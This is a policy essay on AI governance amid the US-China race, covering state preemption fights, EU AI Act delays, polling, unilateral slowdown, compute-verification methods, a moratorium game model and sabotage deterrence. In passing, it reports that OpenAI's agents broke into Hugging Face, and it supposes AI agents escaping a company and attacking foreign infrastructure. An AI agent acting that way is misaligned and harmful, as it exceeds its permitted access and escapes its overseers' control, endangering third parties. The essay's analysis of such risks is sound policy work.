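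Leadership was only one of the stated concerns. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) also lists the burden on companies and ideological bias in state laws. Companies had their own reasons to want a single rule. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that the technology industry's representative emphasised the cost of complying with different state laws, especially for small firms. Butler (2025) writes in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that technology companies have complained about this patchwork since California's 2020 privacy law, well before ChatGPT. Butler runs a privacy group that opposes pre-emption, but the early date suggests that the industry would have sought pre-emption even without a race against China.

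The administration has also been inconsistent about China. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Worry about China can lead to more regulation as well as less. In November members of both parties pushed to write stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill.

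The race argument has not persuaded Congress to override the states. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the 2025 effort to remove the ten-year bar. Other Republicans still object, including Doug Fiefia, a state representative in Utah. He told Keith's panel that a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI" and that states should keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety.

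Colorado has retreated furthest. Its 2024 law would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. No court had yet ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Polis had voiced doubts about the burden on companies when he signed the original law, and the state had already postponed it in 2025.

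The campaign may also have delayed federal safety rules by combining them with pre-emption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. Members of Congress who wanted the audits but not the freeze could not vote for them separately.

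### Europe's delayed rules

The European Union's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants or assessing borrowers. For these uses, companies must manage the risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Companies were meant to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year postponement. The European Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed linking the start of the rules to the arrival of the standards, with final deadlines in case the standards were never finished. The law adopted in 2026 set fixed dates instead, delaying the rules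 by 16 months for most high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028.

Unfinished standards would be a practical reason for the delay even without a race. Competition mattered too, since the Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut costs for European business. That effort followed Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economy, which warned of falling behind the United States and China. Washington was also pressing Europe to regulate American technology companies less.

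The Commission proposed delaying the act's high-risk rules but not its main duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. If it had mainly wanted to help Europe compete at the frontier, those duties would have been the obvious ones to postpone. The high-risk rules affect banks, hospitals and employers as well as AI companies, so compliance costs and the missing standards explain the delay better than a race to build the strongest model.

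### Laws, hearings and private agreements

Several American states passed AI laws despite the warnings about China. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it days after Trump's December order. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* also lists Illinois' SB 315, from early 2026, among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported.

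These laws are weaker than some earlier proposals. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models. Hochul obtained changes that cut New York's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the law closer to California's. Such compromises could reflect fear of losing the race, but both states also have large technology industries to protect, and Hochul wanted consistent rules across states.

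National politicians have had several opportunities to discuss AI. Two months after the 2023 letter, Altman testified before a Senate committee, and senators held a series of mostly closed forums that autumn. In November 2026, House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, and more than two dozen members have joined. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month and have promised to investigate AI companies. Hearings show that legislators are paying attention, but Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI.

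The executive branch moved towards oversight after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find security flaws. In May 2026 the administration was reportedly considering requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Some later discussions excluded the public. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies about frontier rules, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints from smaller developers who could not see the result.

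The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is public, but only one page long. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord is evidence that safety can still get a president's attention during a race, but much weaker evidence of public deliberation, because the president and six companies made it without a vote in Congress.

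China's rules also weaken the claim that a country in a race cannot regulate. Beijing requires security assessments of public chatbots and, since September 2025, labels on AI-generated content. In 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI and relaxed several of them after collecting comments, for instance by exempting research that provides no service to the public. Companies and experts could influence the details, but citizens could not vote the rules down or campaign freely against them. The content rules are also weak evidence of how China would treat a limit on frontier development.

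### Which effects get attention

Concerns about electricity bills, water and farmland have drawn the most concrete political response. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that both Republican and Democratic politicians are distancing themselves from data centres, and voters restricted them in dozens of local measures that November. These effects are local, and people can easily tell which authority to complain to. The White House's March framework would leave local governments in charge of where data centres go.

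Children's use of chatbots is another common concern, appearing in the White House framework and in several state laws. The Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes the framework as an attempt to attract support from both parties. The article also lists electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education among the framework's principles, but not job losses or the power of AI companies.

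People talk a lot about AI's effect on jobs, but legislators have mostly proposed to study it. The June draft would fund such research. Amodei suggests going further, with insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs. He believes that hostility to data centres largely reflects wider economic fears. If he is right, a local ban on data centres may express worry about jobs without protecting them.

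Legislators pay less attention to concentration of power than its possible consequences deserve. Amodei warns that a government with automated weapons and surveillance could escape democratic control, and that AI companies could grow powerful enough to capture the state. He proposes banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and stopping agencies from buying personal data in bulk. Democrats have promised to investigate surveillance and ties between the White House and the industry. Those investigations can expose abuses, but they leave open the question of who should control a system far more capable than any existing one.

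### What the public prefers

Polls that mention China have generally found support for caution. In mid-2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked about 1,000 Americans whether they preferred a "careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The wording favoured that answer, because it presented caution as protection from America's enemies.

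In the same survey, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing so that no country built a dangerously powerful system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China. The first option assumes that the United States could enforce restrictions on other countries, so the result does not show how many people would accept caution if China refused to follow.

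Gallup asked about the trade-off between safety and speed more directly in a 2025 survey of just over 3,000 adults. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% preferred speed even with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, but 79% of the same respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup's partner was a think tank that Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to favour a slower pace. Most respondents apparently wanted both rules and a lead, and the survey does not show which they would give up if they had to choose.

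Public concern appears to have remained high. A 2026 NBC News poll found that 70% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll that November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll cannot separate voters who feared superintelligence from those who disliked higher electricity bills.

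### Slow laws and fast models

The strongest evidence for crowding out is the difference in speed between AI and lawmaking. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so most of the high-risk rules will start more than six and a half years later. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but its duties begin only in January 2027. A developer whose compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, would multiply it in those 18.5 months by:

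4^(18.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 8.5

Lawmakers are often slow for good reasons, such as consulting the people a rule will affect and giving companies time to prepare. Even a developer with no competitors could outpace them, and racing worsens the problem to the extent that it speeds up development. In Gan's racing scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months. The first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A legislature that waited until capability had risen halfway would have about three months to act, with three-quarters of the danger still ahead. These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions, including that AI makes research ten times faster by the end of the period.

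Visible accidents can speed up political action. The accord came about eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Martin attributes the wider shift in opinion that September to the attack, attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research, and people's growing experience of what AI can do. But relying on accidents to prompt action only works if the first ones are small enough to learn from.

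### Would losing the race take away the choice?

Supporters of racing reply that deliberation is worth little to a country that another power can coerce. Amodei makes a version of this argument, claiming that if AI can do the work of millions of geniuses, it will become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also argues that an authoritarian state with such a lead could use AI to make repression permanent, so he wants democracies to form a coalition, share chips and deny them to rivals.

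The reply depends on how much delay a public decision would cause. A three-year lead is about five times the average gap between the best American and Chinese models, and China would have to close that gap before building such a lead. Requiring a company to publish a safety plan or report an accident takes staff time but is very unlikely to cause a delay of years. California has imposed such requirements since January 2026, and the leading models are still American. On this argument, a long American pause that China did not join would be far more dangerous, though the danger would still depend on whether Beijing wants a decisive lead in superintelligence, which its public statements do not establish.

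Amodei wants democracies to lead and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. He accepts that a government or a company could escape public control at home as well as abroad. A country could therefore win the race and still leave its citizens with little say over AI. If the purpose of winning is to preserve their choice, they need courts, elections and laws that can restrain that government or company before it becomes too powerful.

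## Could the United States slow down alone, or together with China?

A federal law could slow every American developer at once, but it would not bind Chinese developers. How much a slowdown would weaken the United States' position relative to China depends on how fast Chinese developers could advance with fewer new American models to learn from, and on whether the Chinese government would accept limits of its own.

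### Slowing down alone

In December 2026 ChinaTalk compared two ways the United States might slow down. The government could restrict what developers put into their models, for example by capping compute or limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The government could instead let developers keep building but require them to hold each new model longer for safety tests. Chinese developers would then wait longer for American models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the lead to hold and perhaps grow. If so, Washington could regulate without first reaching an agreement with Beijing.

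If American developers alone gave up half of their compute, their compute advantage over Chinese developers would fall from 16 times to 8 times. At the Institute for Progress' rate of about 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute, the average measured lead would shrink from 7 months to roughly 3.75. ChinaTalk's own estimate, which allows for models that American companies keep to themselves, would shrink from 9 months to roughly 5.75. If they gave up three-quarters of their compute, they would lose about 6.5 months, nearly the whole measured lead.

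The loss would probably grow over time, because developers would run fewer experiments and improve their algorithms more slowly. The calculation also assumes that all American developers cut back. A company that cut back alone would also lose 3.25 months to its American rivals, and American developers are usually only a few months apart.

A one-time cut is also cheaper than a freeze. Suppose American developers stopped adding compute altogether while Chinese developers kept adding it, and algorithms improved equally fast in both countries. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the lead would shrink as follows:

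| Growth of Chinese compute | Lead lost per year | Time until a 7-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 1.9 months | 3.7 years |
| 2-fold a year | 3.25 months | 2.2 years |
| 3.3-fold a year, the recent world average | 5.6 months | 1.25 years |

TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment. A two-year freeze would shorten the lead by about 4 months in the first row of the table and 11 months in the last. The first row looks closer to China's situation. ChinaTalk put China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Before the new rule on rented chips, the Institute for Progress expected China to add 1.3 million in 2027, which would increase its compute by less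 than 50%. But China's total is very uncertain, and its leading developers' compute could grow faster than the country's if they took a larger share of its chips.

The table also probably overstates how quickly Chinese developers would catch up, because they would have less to copy as they approached a frontier that had stopped moving. ChinaTalk thinks they would be 13 to 14 months behind today if they could not follow American work at all.

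### Holding models back

A longer wait before release would not slow research inside American companies, so it is not pacing in the strict sense. Its effect on the American lead depends on how much Chinese developers need access to finished American models. Suppose Chinese developers normally match an American model seven months after its release, American developers normally release models as soon as they finish them, and a new rule delays each release by six months.

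| Case | Chinese lag behind the best American model in existence | Chinese lag behind the best American model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 7 months | 7 months |
| Delay, with no effect on Chinese developers | 7 months | 1 month |
| Delay, with Chinese developers set back six months | 13 months | 7 months |

The last row shows roughly the most the United States could gain, because 13 months is close to the gap ChinaTalk expects if China could not follow at all. The real effect should lie between the last two rows, because a release date has less effect on the other ways Chinese developers learn from American ones.

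Anthropic's delay of Mythos from February to June 2026 is a first, weak test. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model of the same standard by the end of the year. A match in December would come ten months after Anthropic first held the model back and six months after its general release. That timing would fit the view that Chinese developers depend on access, but one prediction from a company with a product to sell is little evidence.

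Delaying a model's release keeps Chinese developers from distilling it, so a delay adds less if other defences already prevent much of that distillation. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk is not sure such defences will hold, because resellers give Chinese users access to Claude through foreign proxies and some sell the conversations as training data. Withholding a model prevents this completely. American companies would lose sales during the delay, though ChinaTalk doubts that the money would necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

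Rules that only require developers to publish a safety policy or test for dangerous capabilities would delay them far less than either approach, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls such rules relatively cheap. They would barely change the lead, but they would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants.

### What could go wrong

Theft is the most serious weakness in the case for slowing down alone. Someone who copies a model's parameters has the model itself and does not need to distil it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A slowdown makes theft more valuable, because a stolen model stays close to the frontier for longer. Keeping a model in storage for six months also gives thieves six more months to steal it. Developers would have to spend part of the extra time on security,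 as Anthropic says it is doing during its winter delay.

China's chip industry could also improve while the United States waited. DeepSeek has already adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, according to the Harvard Kennedy School, but Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. A slowdown of a year or two would probably end before Chinese factories closed much of that gap, but one that lasted into the 2030s might give them enough time to do so.

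The two routes to a slower race also conflict. The United States is best placed to slow down alone if it keeps Chinese developers short of chips and shuts them out of American models, but Beijing objects to these measures. Its foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule on remote access to chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Washington might have to relax some of these controls to get an agreement, and would then depend on China to honor it.

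### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The two governments began formal talks on AI in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that they would hold a dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). It would be the first on AI under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

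Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. The main difference between them is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side has explained which incidents would qualify.

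The incident channel addresses a real danger. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government could now reassure the other. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

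Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

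This understanding is weaker than it sounds because it rests so far on one minister's television interview. No written statement from the summit contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), or whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The new understanding covers more kinds of operation than that agreement did.

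Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, and in July he had called for shared international rules and technical standards. Trump, by contrast, told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that even the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism.

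China has not shown itself to be as ready for a slowdown as this contrast suggests. When Amodei called for a slower pace in a September essay that also warned of the danger of a Chinese lead, Beijing dismissed this as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Xi called for coordination but did not offer to limit Chinese development. Trump has not ruled out all shared rules with China. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

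The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government seems to have published a result by early December. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would build on the exchange about testing that Bessent described, without requiring either country to reveal how much compute it has.

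Washington has kept to voluntary measures at home. Companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). Trump created a government unit in October to keep the United States ahead. His next chance to talk to Xi is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which he says Xi will attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

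### Could either side check a limit?

Neither country would keep to a limit for long if it suspected the other of cheating. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". An outsider cannot see how capable a model is, but the chips and electricity used in a large training run are physical and harder to hide.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ten ways to check whether a country is keeping to a limit on AI. A country can use some of them without another country's permission, including satellite images, energy monitoring and customs records. Others need consent, such as inspections of data centres and chip factories, or chips that report their own location and use. Cold War treaties combined both kinds. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1972 not to interfere with each other's satellites,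 and from 1988 each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

Counting would start at the chip factories, because there are so few of them. Inspectors could register every advanced chip as it leaves TSMC or SMIC and later visit data centres to confirm that the chips are where their owners reported them. They would not have to check each one. If a share f of the registered chips is missing or doing forbidden work, and inspectors examine k chips at random, then:

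chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 1% of the chips cheating, a sample of 300 would find at least one of them 95% of the time.

Inspectors can find chips more easily than they can find out what the chips compute. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking how chips have been used in training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of a recorded run and check whether it produced the snapshot. A developer that had hidden a run could not supply a matching record. The method would need tamper-resistant chips, and the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 were not built for it.

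Electricity use and satellite images can reveal large data centres today. At the efficiency of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 116 megawatts for computing alone. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, they need about 208 megawatts, so a secret Chinese training run on domestic chips would be easier to notice than one on Nvidia's. Such sites need substations and power lines, and they turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI already estimates a data centre's power from satellite images by counting and measuring its cooling fans. These estimates show how large a site is, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers.

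### What would escape

Smaller sites are much harder to find. A data centre of 25 megawatts uses no more power than a medium-sized factory. At Abilene's efficiency it would hold 21,600 H100-equivalents. If it ran at 40% of its peak, it would reach 10^26 operations, about a third of the 100,000-chip, 90-day run in the first section's example, in:

10^26 ÷ (21,600 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 134 days

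A developer could also spread a larger run over several such sites. But 750 H100s, the new American threshold for rented chips, would need more than ten years to do the same work. A limit would therefore have to cover sites far smaller than the ones satellites can easily identify, but it would not have to cover every server room.

A register of chips would also have a large gap from the start, because the number of chips smuggled into China is uncertain. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for the total by the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 each. Beijing would have to declare chips it has never admitted importing, and Washington could not be sure that the declaration was complete.

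Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit. The Institute for Progress' conversion implies that they reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3.2 each year. At that rate, the same result would take about a tenth of the compute after two years, and the hidden site could shrink from 25 megawatts to about 2.5. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time agree on how much algorithms had improved without making developers reveal their methods.

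A limit on training would also leave the chips free to run existing models. Many copies of a good model can work on AI research, and reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model. Inspectors might distinguish pretraining from serving customers by the data that passes between chips, since pretraining needs much more of it. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from ordinary use. Monitoring compute and electricity is therefore best suited to checking a limit on very large pretraining runs, and much less suited to checking a limit on automated research, which worries Amodei most.

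### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

Verification matters less if each country would rather stop than race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen with superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure derived from surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. Each state's best choice depends on the capability gap between them, how much better winning is than losing, how bad a loss of control would be, and how certain both are that someone can build superintelligence.

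The model produces four situations. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and if neither fears it enough, both race. At levels of fear in between, each state does what it expects the other to do. In the fourth situation, one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

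A simplified example shows where the boundaries come from. Suppose the two states are level, so that each wins half the time if they make the same choice, while a state that races against one that pauses wins 80% of the time. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs both states C. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5, and racing is worth:

0.8 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C) = 0.68 − 0.12 × C

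Pausing is then at least as good as racing once C reaches 1.5. If the rival races, a state that pauses still faces a disaster caused by the rival most of the time, so C has to reach 7.5 before pausing is better. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
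| Loser gets nothing, 15% risk | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Loser gets 0.3, 15% risk | 0.75 | 5 |
| Loser gets nothing, 5% risk | 6.5 | 27.5 |

The second row is consistent with Roussel and colleagues' finding that a pause becomes easier when losing is less terrible. They also find that a pause is easier when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible, because states then have less reason to expect a sprint to succeed. The third row shows how much the stability of a pause depends on the estimated risk. If a government puts the risk at 5%, it must consider a catastrophe more than four times as bad before a mutual pause is stable.

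In practice, a slowdown depends on how dangerous governments believe the race to be. Roussel and colleagues present evidence that concern is rising, including a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But much of this evidence is about researchers and the American public, and the president has called the danger a hoax. Xi's public statements on human control do not make clear what risk he has in mind. The American lead is a further difficulty because it makes possible the fourth situation, in which the United States pauses and China races.

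The model also makes simplifying assumptions that favour a moratorium. It assumes that a pause is perfectly safe and lasts as long as each state wants. It also assumes that each side knows what the other chose, although the paper acknowledges that a lack of ways to verify an agreement could prevent one. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, answered that campaign by pointing to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. The announcement shows one company's ambition, not a decision by the Chinese state, but such news makes an American pause harder to defend.

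### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to hold back the race that doesn't require rivals to trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival acquire AI that could dominate it, so a state that expects sabotage has little reason to pursue such AI. The three call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already roughly describes the position of the major powers.

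A state could escalate its sabotage in steps, first spying on the rival's project, then secretly interfering with its training runs, then openly attacking its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons, and bombing them only as a last resort. To make deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to each other, build large data centres away from cities and consider mutual inspections. Deterrence would therefore rely on some of the same information as a treaty.

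Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a breakthrough in automated research might leave no outward sign. It is also unclear which step towards superintelligence should trigger an attack. States that act early would be attacking ordinary commercial projects, and those that wait may fail.

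Sabotage might also achieve too little. In December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and its largest site, in Abilene, had about 510,000 a few months later. Destroying all of Abilene would leave the company with about 71% of its compute. By the Institute for Progress' conversion, that would set it back by:

3.25 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.71) ≈ 1.6 months

The actual setback could be larger if the attackers ruined a training run or killed key staff. Even so, a state would be risking war with a nuclear power for a fairly short delay, and copies of the model's parameters would survive elsewhere. Repeated secret attacks on many sites might delay a developer for longer at less risk. Defenders of the proposal can also reply that deterrence requires only enough doubt in the rival, not certain success.

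Secrecy is also a problem, because a threat deters only if the rival knows about it. Rendall and colleagues warn that after a hidden cyberattack, a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. Threats of sabotage would also make accidents more dangerous. A training run can fail, or an agent can break into a foreign network, without any government intending it. Governments that expect sabotage would be quicker to blame each other, and would need a working incident channel even more than they do now.
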